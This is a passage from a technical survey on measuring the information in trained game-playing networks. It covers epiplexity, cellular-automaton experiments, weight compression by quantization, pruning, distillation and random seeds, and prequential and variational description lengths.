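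Finzi and colleagues show that trying to repair sophistication by adding a time limit to its definition makes the measure useless. In a standard version of sophistication, the model must be a program that stops on every input. This rules out a universal interpreter, a program that runs any other program, because some programs never stop. With a time limit, the model can be an interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps. The same tiny interpreter can then be the model for every string, with everything else in the data part.

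### Epiplexity: structure within a time limit

Finzi and colleagues instead limit the running time of the two-part code itself and apply it to a random source of data, not a single string. Let $X$ be the dataset, and let $\mathcal{P}_T$ contain all programs that can both calculate the probability of any possible dataset and generate samples, in each case within $T$ steps. The best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \{|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\},$$

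where $|P|$ is its length in bits and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over possible datasets. The epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy are the two parts of this minimum:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^*(X)] .$$

Epiplexity $S_T$ is the structure worth putting into the model, given the time available. The time-bounded entropy $H_T$ is what that model still cannot predict. Coin flips have high $H_T$ and almost no epiplexity. A source that produces either 010101… or 101010… with equal probability has little of either.

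Pseudorandom generators show how a deterministic process can create information in this sense. Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 256 bits, because the seed determines the rest. An observer with unlimited time could try all $2^{256}$ seeds and find the right one. For an observer with realistic limits, a good generator's output is practically indistinguishable from a million coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a seed of $k$ bits and an output of $n$ bits, the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

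$$n - k - n\varepsilon(k) - c,$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ is the tiny advantage that a feasible test can have over guessing. Here, that is nearly the full million bits. The epiplexity stays close to zero, since there is nothing to learn from the output except that it looks random.

This is consistent with the older rules, which assume unlimited computation. Under a time limit, a function can be easy to run but infeasible to reverse, and the new information comes from this asymmetry. If a short, fast program could reverse the function, the observer could recover the simple input and would gain little information.

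For a game network, the relevant time limit is a single evaluation, which takes about 8.5 billion multiplications in AlphaGo Zero. The rules determine the best move in every position, but a single evaluation is too short to work it out from them. A program that must answer this quickly can still do well if it has stored patterns that a search would otherwise have to rediscover. On this view, the information in the weights comes from the computation done in self-play, which uses about $10^{22}$ multiplications to find such patterns, and training stores some of them in the weights.

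### Cellular automata

Pseudorandom generators create only randomness. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether a simple process can also create structure that a network can learn. These automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

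Transformers were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead from its current state. The training curves were then used to calculate the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of a dataset of 100 million predicted cells.

| Rule | What the network had to predict | Training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern | Quickly reached the best possible result | Low | Low |
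| 30 | A row that looks random | Made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex but partly regular patterns | Kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 15 turns each cell into the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has moved 48 places, so there is very little to learn. Under rule 54, small patterns move along the row and collide. A network can learn to recognize these patterns and what happens when they meet, so it can make better predictions without simulating every step. The programs for the three rules differ by a few bits and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither program length nor computing time alone determines how much learnable structure the output contains.

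In another experiment, hiding part of the input made the network learn more. The network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five starting cells hidden. Generating this data is easy, but predicting it well requires working out what the hidden cells could have been. The training computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the epiplexity grew too. Predicting data can thus require a longer program than generating it.

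Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. One model output the final row directly. The other, which they call looped, wrote out every fourth row and used these intermediate rows to reach the result. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the looped model suddenly gave the shorter total code, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They think the looped model had probably learned the simple rule itself and was applying it repeatedly. Models with two, four or eight stages showed no advantage over the direct model, presumably because each stage still had to jump too many steps ahead.

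If this explanation is right, the direct model needed a long list of patterns and collisions only because it lacked the time to simulate. Finzi and colleagues expect this reversal to be rare with natural data, where the simple underlying program is usually far out of reach.

### Does this explain AlphaZero?

In an appendix on emergence, Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chess. Minimax is a short program that finds the optimal strategy, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm are short, but its network has tens of millions of weights. They conclude that the computation produced the information in the weights and that with unlimited computation "the best strategy contains little information".

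This is an argument by analogy. The appendix contains no estimate of epiplexity for self-play games, and the chess data that Finzi and colleagues measured elsewhere are human games from Lichess. The network's tens of millions of weights don't establish that it stores a lot of information, since many of them may be redundant. A short, fast program for superhuman Go could also exist. The slowness of minimax doesn't rule this out, since a superhuman player need not be perfect. Still, decades of work on Go programs did not produce one, which is some evidence that the stored knowledge is necessary.

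The theorems provide less support than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, some data sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the data in bits. For the 8.3 billion bits of AlphaGo Zero's moves, $\log_2 n$ is only 33. Even allowing for an unknown constant factor, this is a very weak guarantee compared with a file of 770 million bits. The proof uses a function with a built-in secret key. It shows by counting that a short program cannot handle every key, but it does not identify a key that such a program would fail on. The structure in this example is the key, and the proof does not show that a short, fast program could have produced it.

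The claim that matters most here is that a short program can create a large amount of learnable structure. The only support for it is the evidence from the automata and a conjecture. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, even for an observer with somewhat more time than the program took to run, but they have not proved this.

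The epiplexity of self-play data also depends heavily on the time limit $T$. If a particular record of AlphaGo Zero's self-play came from a run with a fixed order of operations, and $T$ is large enough to repeat the whole training, then the training program with its seed is one of the permitted programs. It reproduces the record exactly, so the epiplexity is at most 8 million bits. If $T$ is very small, hardly any useful model can run, and the epiplexity is again low. High values are possible only in between, when the observer has time to use a network but not to retrain it from scratch.

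The choice of model also matters in practice. No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and infer the length of the model from how training proceeds. Anyone who had tried only direct models would have missed the much shorter description that the looped model gives. Of the two estimation methods they use, one typically gives values several times higher than the other, although both tend to rank datasets in a similar order. The estimates can therefore distinguish rule 30 from rule 54, but they can't provide a precise denominator for a compression ratio.

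### Self-play in language models

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses epiplexity to study why self-play often stalls in language models. In these systems, one model invents tasks, solves them and sometimes also checks the answers. Many improve for a few rounds and then plateau or get worse. In one earlier system, the model drifted towards trivial tasks, such as writing a function that returns its input.

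Liu and colleagues treat epiplexity as a measure of the learnable information in the generated tasks. Tasks that are too easy, like rule 15, or too hard for the solver, like rule 30, contain little of it. They argue that the learnable information should increase from round to round for self-play to keep working.

They tested this on three kinds of small programming problems, in which the solver had to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that matched given inputs and outputs. Finding the program yielded by far the most learnable information. Stronger task-writing models produced more learnable information, but as the solver became larger, the measured amount first rose and then fell. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated strongly instead of growing, which matches the instability others have reported.

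Liu and colleagues compare the fall for large solvers with the drop in the looped model, but suggest a different cause, that large models simply memorize the tasks. Memorization is hard to reconcile with a shorter model, since storing many individual answers takes more bits than storing a general pattern. A simpler possibility is that larger language models already contain much of what could be learned from the tasks. The estimate counts only what a model gains during the new training, so prior knowledge would lower it. Liu and colleagues also caution that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that learnable information need not be useful for solving the task.

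They also argue that a closed loop without outside information must eventually run out of things to learn, and recommend adding documents or other external sources. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play without any, so a closed loop can learn a great deal before it reaches that limit. But Go has two advantages over the programming tasks: the rules determine the result of every game correctly, and the opponent is always exactly as strong as the player. A language model that writes its own tasks has to learn to keep them at the right difficulty, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it did not do so reliably.

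## How small can the weight file be made without weakening play?

A training program like AlphaGo Zero's can recreate a set of weights from about 8 million bits, but only after some $10^{22}$ multiplications. Running the network on a phone requires a file that unpacks in seconds, so engineers shrink the finished weights or restrict their form before training starts. As with any practical measure of description length, the size of the resulting file is only an upper bound. The compression ratios below divide the size of the original file, at 32 bits per weight, by the size of the smaller file.

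### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, such as the 16 that 4 bits can represent. Weights in one part of a network can be much larger than in another, so the file usually stores them in small groups, each with its own scale factor. The decoder multiplies the rounded numbers by their group's scale factor. A 16-bit scale factor for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

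Entropy coding can then shorten the file without further loss by giving the most common values the shortest codes, as Lichess does with likely moves. If half of all weights round to zero and the rest spread evenly over the other 15 values, the average code length is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 15$, or about 2.95 bits per weight instead of 4. The decoder also needs the table of codes, which is tiny for 16 values. Before rounding, entropy coding saves little because the last digits of a 32-bit weight look random. This is probably why gzip saved less than 8% on the network that Delétang and colleagues tested.

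Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Requential Coding* that the best quantization methods for language models use 4 bits per weight or fewer, with a minor loss of performance. The limit for a game network could be different. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network with 6.32 million weights. Quantizing only the weights reproduced the network's choices faithfully. But a version that ran entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, which also rounds the intermediate results, agreed with the original on the top move in only 13.3% to 25.9% of positions. The intermediate results are not part of the file, so this failure doesn't show that the file must be larger, but it does show that a complete description of the network must specify the arithmetic the decoder uses.

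### Removing weights

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, usually those that were already closest to zero, and often trains the remaining ones a little further to repair the damage. The smaller file must record which weights remain. In a network with 24 million weights, about the size of AlphaGo Zero's, removing 90% leaves 2.4 million. Specifying which ones takes

$$\log_2 \binom{24\text{ million}}{2.4\text{ million}} \approx 11.3 \text{ million bits},$$

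or about 4.7 bits for each remaining weight. The table uses this figure and the scale factors from above. All sizes are in millions of bits.

| Form of the network | Weights | Scale factors | Positions | Total | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 32 bits | 768 | – | – | 768 | 1 |
| All weights, 8 bits | 192 | 6 | – | 198 | 3.9 |
| All weights, 4 bits | 96 | 6 | – | 102 | 7.5 |
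| 10% of weights, 32 bits | 76.8 | – | 11.3 | 88 | 8.7 |
| 10% of weights, 8 bits | 19.2 | 0.6 | 11.3 | 31 | 25 |
| 10% of weights, 4 bits | 9.6 | 0.6 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 36 |

In the last row, the positions take more space than the weights. Leaving out the positions and scale factors would raise the ratio from 36 to 80. Listing each position as a 25-bit number would take 60 million bits and lower the ratio below 36. Removing whole filters instead of single weights leaves very little position data to store, since a network with 40 layers of 256 filters needs only about 10,000 yes-or-no entries, but it also removes the useful weights in those filters.

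We can't tell from this arithmetic whether the network would still play well. Even if the network did, the smallest file in the table is more than twice as long as the 8-million-bit training program, so that file can't be the shortest description of a network this strong.

Some weights can be removed without weakening play. During training, Braun's network had two extra outputs, which predicted the search's next set of move probabilities and the remaining length of the game. They helped the shared layers learn, but the network doesn't need them to choose a move, so the playing copy omits them.

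### Restricting the weights before training

Another approach is to give the weights a form that takes fewer numbers to describe. One of AlphaGo Zero's main layers can be written as a matrix of 2,304 by 256 weights. A low-rank version replaces this matrix with the product of two thin ones, for example 2,304 by 32 and 32 by 256. The two thin matrices contain 81,920 numbers instead of 589,824, and there are no positions to store because the form is fixed in advance.

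Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restrict the whole network at once. They write its $D$ weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $P$ a random matrix and $z$ a list of only $d$ numbers. Training changes $z$ and nothing else. Pseudorandom generators produce $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the file needs two seeds and the $d$ numbers, and the decoder needs the generators and the network's architecture.

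The smallest $d$ that works is the intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the only requirement is that each group adds up to a given sum. These ten conditions make the intrinsic dimension 10 and leave the other 990 dimensions free. There is no such formula for a real network, so one has to train with larger and larger $d$ until performance is good enough, which Li and colleagues define as 90% of what the best fully trained network achieves.

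One test used the Atari game Pong and a network of 1,005,974 weights whose only input was the pixels on the screen. Training in 6,000 dimensions reached the 90% mark. At 32 bits each, 6,000 numbers take 192,000 bits, for a compression ratio of 168. Balancing a pole on a cart took 4 dimensions for a network of 562 weights, and making a simulated human walk took 700 for a network of 166,673.

The 90% threshold is fairly lenient. Pong is played to 21 points, and the reward is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. Li and colleagues shift rewards so that the minimum is zero, which makes the best possible Pong reward 42. If the fully trained network wins 21–0, a player that wins 21–4 meets the threshold with a reward of 38. Matching the full performance of a very well-tuned network can require nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights.

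Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how far such a bound can lie above the information stored. They trained a network to memorize random labels for 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and it took 190,000 dimensions to get 90% of them right. At 32 bits each, that is 6.1 million bits, but the labels contain only 166,000 bits. The description is therefore at least 37 times longer than what the network memorized. Some of this excess comes from using 32-bit numbers, which they point out could also be quantized.

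*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) returned to the question using small networks with 10 to 50 inputs. It cautions that the measured dimension depends on both the accepted loss and the training algorithm. After some further training, pruned networks often did as well as networks trained in a random subspace, with fewer adjustable numbers. A pruned network's file must also store the positions of the remaining weights, but at 4.7 bits per weight, as in the example above, they add only about 15% to the size of 32-bit weights.

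### Copying a player into a smaller network

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The file contains only the student, because the decoder can run it without the teacher or the training examples.

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, applied this to DQN, DeepMind's early Atari player. A DQN network estimates the future score after each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. For each of ten games, they recorded a trained DQN network's estimates over 500 hours of play and trained students of three sizes on the recordings. The table gives the students' scores as a percentage of the teacher's.

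| Network | Weights | Compression ratio | Mean of ten games | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1,693,362 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large student | 427,874 | 4.0 | 108% | 143% | 79% |
| Medium student | 113,346 | 15 | 102% | 164% | 49% |
| Small student | 61,954 | 27 | 84% | 137% | 21% |

On average, the medium student played as well as a teacher 15 times its size. Rusu and colleagues suspect that DQN needs its size mainly during training, when the network has to represent a sequence of changing strategies, and that a much smaller network can represent the final strategy. Training a smaller DQN network directly gives considerably worse results. DeepChess reports the same for its small evaluation network.

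*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes a similar case in Go. Several attempts to train a small AlphaZero-type network failed to produce both a good policy and a good value, but networks with under a million weights learned both when they used MobileNet blocks, a type of layer designed for phones. So failed training at a given size doesn't show that no network of that size can play well.

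Rusu and colleagues also trained one network to play all ten games. It had 6.8 million weights and averaged 89% of the teachers' scores, while ten separate medium students had 1.1 million weights in total and averaged 102%. Combining games in one network therefore doesn't automatically give a shorter description, though Rusu and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest possible network in this experiment.

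### Networks stored as lists of random seeds

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, reached much higher ratios with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random networks, lets them all play, and keeps the best 20 as parents. Each child is a copy of a parent with a little random noise added to every weight:

$$\theta^n = \theta^{n-1} + \sigma\,\varepsilon(\tau_n).$$

Here $\theta^n$ is the list of weights after $n$ mutations, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\varepsilon(\tau_n)$ is the noise that a pseudorandom generator produces from the seed $\tau_n$. The first ancestor's seed and one seed for each mutation are enough to describe the final network.

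Each network had more than 4 million weights, and each seed took 28 bits. The final Atari networks shrank by factors of 8,000 to 50,000, or to about 570 and 90 seeds respectively. They played roughly as well as networks trained with the standard methods of the time. The genetic algorithm had the best score in three of the 13 games, the same number as DQN.

The decoder must also produce the noise. Such and colleagues used a large precomputed table, so a full count must include either the table or a program that generates it. Rebuilding the weights also takes some computation, as *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019), which reuses the method, mentions. But adding 570 sets of noise to 4 million weights takes only about 2 billion additions, far less computation than repeating the training, in which the networks played through a billion frames of each game.

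These descriptions can be shortened further without changing the network. Such and colleagues explain that a seed only has to distinguish the children of one parent. Each generation has at most 1,000 children, so 10 bits per seed are enough, which would raise the ratios by a factor of 2.8. The ratios also depend on the choice of original file. Such and colleagues' network has the same layer sizes as Rusu and colleagues' teacher but more than its 1.7 million weights, probably because the layers handle the edges of the image differently. The ratios would fall by more than half if they were measured against the smaller network.

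In Skiing and Venture, the best network of the first generation beat DQN's final score. That generation consists of 1,000 random networks, so 10 bits are enough to identify the best one, and the compression ratio is over 12 million. The ratio is this high mainly because DQN's score was easy to beat in these two games.

The method works only for networks that evolved in this way. A network trained in the usual way, by small corrections to its weights, can end up with any combination of them, and there is no reason to expect that a short list of seeds would reproduce it.

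### What counts as equally good play?

All of these ratios depend on how much distortion is accepted, as Rusu and colleagues' student networks show. The best ratio is 15 if a student must match the teacher's average over ten games, and 27 if 80% of that average is enough. If the student must reach at least 75% of the teacher's score in every game, the ratio drops to 4, because only the large student does so in Space Invaders.

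A student network can closely reproduce its teacher's score estimates and still play much worse. Rusu and colleagues compared three ways of training students of the same size as the teacher. In Breakout, students trained to minimise the squared error in these estimates reached only 34% of the teacher's game score. Students trained only on the teacher's preferred action reached 78%, and those trained to match action probabilities, computed from the estimates so as to strongly favour the best actions, reached 95%. The first group did reproduce the estimates closely, but the estimates for different actions are often nearly equal, so a tiny error can change which action the student chooses. The three methods differed much less in Pong and Freeway.

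For chess and Go, agreement on the top move is easy to measure, but it treats a switch between two equally good moves the same as a blunder. Even if a compressed network agrees with the original in 99% of positions, it will choose a different move at least once in about 63% of games in which it makes 100 moves. The effect on the results depends on which moves changed.

Value errors affect play differently when the program searches. If compression halved all of a network's value estimates, a player that simply chose the move with the highest value would play exactly as before. But a tree search also uses policy probabilities and visit counts, which would then have more influence, so the search would spread its visits differently. Random errors partly cancel out because the search averages over many positions, but an error that affects a whole type of position, such as blocked pawn structures,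 does not.

Match results measure playing strength most directly, but they are noisy. Braun played 100-game matches, using 50 openings with each colour, and the resulting ratings were uncertain by around 50 Elo points in either direction. A loss of 20 points lowers the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 47%. If there are no draws, it takes roughly 1,200 games to distinguish this from chance. Anyone claiming that compression has not weakened a player should therefore state how large a loss the results rule out.

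The test also has to fix the amount of search. Braun's network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The last tenfold increase gained only 137 points. A compressed version that lost 100 points at 10,000 searches could probably recover them with about five times as many searches. If the smaller network also ran faster, a test with a fixed time per move would hide part of the loss. Braun limits the number of searches instead, which is better for judging the file itself.

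A standard that is easy to meet with search can even be impossible to meet without it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives the ratings of top human professionals as about 3,600 to 3,800. If the standard is to be stronger than all of them, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, could lose more than 1,300 points and still meet it, which might allow a much smaller file. Its network without search is rated 3,055, so it falls short even at full size.

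The test positions matter too, because many Atari games are almost completely predictable. Rusu and colleagues tested their players for up to 30 minutes per game, or 27,000 actions, with at most 18 actions to choose from. A plain list of these actions takes about 113,000 bits, compared with 2 million for the small student. If every game started the same way and had no randomness, replaying such a list could match any player's score. Rusu and colleagues prevented this by starting from positions human experts had reached and making 5% of the actions random.

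### Can one estimate the complexity of the weights directly?

Qiu and colleagues object that the compressed size from quantization and pruning grows with the number of weights, regardless of how much the network has learned. A network with billions of weights that trained on only a few examples can be described briefly by the seed for its initial weights, the examples and the training procedure. But its weights are typically neither mostly zero nor low-rank, and there is a limit to how coarsely one can round them. Codes built from the training run avoid this problem, and random subspaces seem to be less affected by it. When Li and colleagues varied the size of a digit-recognition network by a factor of 24, its intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33.

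A second problem is that each of these methods detects only certain kinds of regularity, as Shaw, Cohan and colleagues point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025). They designed a more general code for transformer weights and built a network by hand that solved a simple algorithmic task and had a very short description under this code. Standard training from random initial weights failed to find such a solution, even when the training goal included keeping the description short. A trained network may therefore be hard to compress because training missed a simpler solution.

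Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, try to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights themselves. They use binarized networks, in which every weight has one of two values, and cut the grid of weights into blocks of 4 by 4. The complexity of each block comes from an existing table. To make such a table, researchers run huge numbers of very small programs and count how often each block appears as output. The more often it appears, the lower its complexity. The estimate for the whole grid is

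$$\sum_j \left(K(r_j) + \log_2 n_j\right),$$

where $r_j$ are the different blocks, $K(r_j)$ is the complexity from the table, and $n_j$ is the number of times each block occurs.

Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 networks of each design and compared this estimate with the entropy of the blocks, which depends only on how often each one occurs. In networks with 3,872 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits, the estimate fell along with the training loss, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for entropy. They take this as evidence that training compresses the network.

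The advantage over entropy shrank as the networks grew, from 0.28 with 872 weights to 0.06 with 21,632, and it disappeared for data from smartphone motion sensors. Sakabe and colleagues had called the advantage consistent in an earlier version, *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025), which covered only handwritten digits and random data.

The correlations are weak evidence of compression. Networks trained on random images with random labels, where there was nothing general to learn, still showed correlations of 0.74 to 0.79. Only the difference from entropy distinguished them from networks that learned general patterns. Sakabe and colleagues also rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so the correlations don't show how many bits the networks lost. They state that they did not directly measure description length.

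For a network the size of AlphaGo Zero's, the estimate would not even be an upper bound. A grid of 24 million random two-valued weights takes about 24 million bits to describe. It contains 1.5 million blocks of 16 weights, but only 65,536 different blocks are possible, so each occurs about 23 times. The formula counts the complexity of each distinct block once and adds $\log_2 23$, or 4.5 bits, for the repetitions, but it omits the bits that specify where each block goes. For the total to reach 24 million bits, the average distinct block would need a complexity of more than 360 bits, although it contains only 16 bits.

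## How can stored information be measured from the course of training?

Suppose a network with AlphaGo Zero's 24 million weights trains on just ten Go positions, each labelled with one move. The ten moves take 85 bits to store. Anyone who has the positions, the training code and the random seed can rebuild the trained weights from those 85 bits. But the weight file takes 768 million bits, or about 102 million if every weight is rounded to 4 bits.

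Allowing for interchangeable units saves few bits. In AlphaGo Zero's network, reordering the 256 filters inside each of the 20 blocks, or the 256 channels that connect the blocks, does not change the output. The saving is at most $21 \times \log_2(256!)$, or about 35,000 bits. Bernstein and Yue point out that such savings become negligible in wide networks, because the number of weights grows much faster. They mention a similar gap for the brain, where counting synapses suggests a capacity of about $10^{14}$ bits, but a 1986 estimate of what human memory actually holds was about $10^9$ bits.

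### The variational code

An early way to avoid paying for every digit of every weight is the variational code, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced for neural networks in 1993. In the version that Blier and Ollivier describe, Alice again sends Bob the labels. The two agree beforehand on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need a precise value and wide for the others. The code length is

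$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs})\right].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or simply the divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode something that follows $\beta$ with a code built for $\alpha$. For example, the spectator who predicted 99% for Black when the true figure was 90% needed 0.21 extra bits per game. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights come from $\beta$.

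Alice can achieve this code length with bits-back coding. She draws a set of weights from $\beta$, using part of another message she wants to send as the random bits for the draw. Once Bob has the weights and labels, he repeats the training, obtains $\beta$, and works out which random bits Alice used. These bits are part of the other message, so their number is subtracted from the code length.

Blier and Ollivier used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 as the prior for each weight. If training leaves a weight's distribution unchanged, $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ and the weight adds no bits to the code. A weight that must be 0.05 ± 0.005 adds about 3.3 bits. A huge network trained on ten positions could have a short variational code, because most of its weights could stay close to the prior.

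### The prequential code

The prequential code, which goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid, transmits labels without sending any weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice uses hers to encode the first batch of labels, and Bob uses his to decode them. Both then train on this batch in the same way, with the same random seed, and use their improved networks for the next batch. After the last batch, Bob has all the labels, and one more round of training gives him Alice's final network.

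For example, let the labels be the results of 4,000 games without draws, sent in four batches of 1,000. The untrained network knows nothing, so the first batch costs 1.0 bit per result. As the network improves, the next three cost 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 bits per result. The whole message takes

$$1{,}000 + 800 + 700 + 650 = 3{,}150 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 4,000 without a network. The number of weights does not appear in this sum. A larger network makes the message longer only if it predicts worse along the way.

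### What Blier and Ollivier measured

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Both datasets have ten classes, so a label takes 3.3 bits to encode without a network. Each ratio below is the size of the labels encoded without a network, divided by the code length.

| Code | MNIST (bits) | Ratio | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (bits) | Ratio | Test accuracy |
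|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 199,000 | 1 | 10% | 166,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | > 8.6 million | < 0.03 | 98.4% | > 428 million | < 0.0004 | 92.9% |
| Pruned or quantized weights | > 400,000 | < 0.5 | 98.4% | > 14 million | < 0.012 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | > 9,280 | < 22 | 90% | > 92,800 | < 1.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24,100 | 8.3 | 95.5% | 89,000 | 1.9 | 61.6% |
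| Prequential | 4,100 | 49 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 3.7 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4,050 | 49 | 99.5% | 34,600 | 4.8 | 93.3% |

The three rows above the variational code use networks from other papers, which often did not report the final loss, so these rows count only the weights and omit the bits needed to correct the network's errors. This matters most for the random subspace. If that network got 90% of the MNIST training labels right, a simple list of corrections would add about 47,000 bits to the 9,280 bits counted for its weights.

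The prequential code was far shorter than the variational code. It worked best with large networks that also classified new images well, while the variational code worked best with small networks that had poor accuracy. Blier and Ollivier found this surprising, since variational training explicitly minimizes the variational code's length. They suspect that the simple form of $\beta$, in which every weight varies independently, fits the real uncertainty badly, or that training does not find the best $\beta$. They don't think the prior is the cause, because several other priors gave similar results.

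Classical theory does not predict such a gap. For a model with $d$ independent parameters and $n$ data points generated by the model, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes should all exceed the entropy of the data by about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. The 428-million-bit file in the table implies about 13 million weights, for which this formula gives roughly 100 million bits on CIFAR-10, but the prequential code took 45,300 bits in total. Deep networks do not meet the formula's conditions, and counting their weights greatly overstates the number of bits needed to describe them.

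The prequential code is weakened by large networks' poor predictions when they have seen only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer than 3.3 bits per label after about 1,000 images, but the whole message became shorter than the plain labels only after about 5,000. Switching reduces this loss by letting Alice use whichever of several networks is best for each batch. Telling Bob which one she used adds very little to the message. This shortened the CIFAR-10 code by almost a quarter. Using a single network and choosing how long to train it before each batch worked nearly as well, with a code of 34,900 bits.

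### Random labels

Blier and Ollivier also gave the MNIST digits random labels. Ordinary training can make a network memorize such labels, but variational training did not. The total code length rose to that of the uncompressed labels, and the part for the weights fell to zero. With the true labels, the total was well below the uncompressed length, and about half of it was for the weights.

No other method could have compressed the random labels either, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists of labels.

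Blier and Ollivier describe this as a case where the network's weights contain no information and no learning has occurred. That is true of the network they trained with the variational method. But if a network has memorized all the random labels through ordinary training, anyone with the images can read the labels off it, so its weights must hold close to 199,000 bits. The labels are still incompressible, because describing the network takes as many bits as it saves in encoding them.

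### How much of the message describes the network?

Bob ends up with both the labels and the network, so some of the bits he received must describe the network. The usual estimate subtracts the cost of the same labels under the final network. If the final network in the earlier example needs 0.6 bits per result, all 4,000 results take 2,400 bits. The difference,

$$3{,}150 - 2{,}400 = 750 \text{ bits},$$

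is the regret. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Here the four batches contribute 400, 200, 100 and 50 bits. A network that stops improving adds almost nothing to the regret, even though every new result still costs 0.6 bits to send.

However, these 750 bits are not a code for the network. Every bit in the message encodes a game result, and Alice can't send only 750 of them, because Bob needs all 3,150 to rebuild the network by this method.

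Finzi and colleagues explain why the subtraction does not even give an upper limit. Both 3,150 and 2,400 are upper limits on the lengths of the shortest descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits can be too small. If the shortest description of the results and network together took 3,000 bits, and the shortest description of the results using the network took 2,000, the network would account for about 1,000 bits, more than the 750 that the subtraction gives. Even if a 750-bit program for the network existed, it might take far longer to run than the original training.

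The estimate has a firmer basis for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. For these networks, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the average regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights. This is plausible because, with fixed inputs and a fixed seed, the labels determine the weights, so on average the weights can't contain more information than the labels. If the final network needs almost no bits for the labels, the regret is nearly the whole prequential code. The result does not cover the example with 4,000 games, where the final network still needs 0.6 bits per result. Value predictions in chess and Go generally leave such a remainder, because even strong players sometimes lose from good positions.

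The regret also includes memorized noise. A network that memorizes 60,000 random labels has a regret of at least about 199,000 bits, because it can't predict the labels in advance, but encoding them takes almost no bits once it has memorized them. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls this a fundamental defect if the aim is to measure knowledge that applies to new data.

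One remedy is to measure the final loss on new data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) studies a quantity of this kind, the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on a test set. If the network in the example needs 0.63 bits per result for new games, the estimate falls from 750 bits to $3{,}150 - 2{,}520 = 630$, and the other 120 bits come from fitting the particular games in the training set. According to the paper, such a number depends on the learning algorithm. It measures how much a certain way of training improves predictions and does not identify specific knowledge in the weights.

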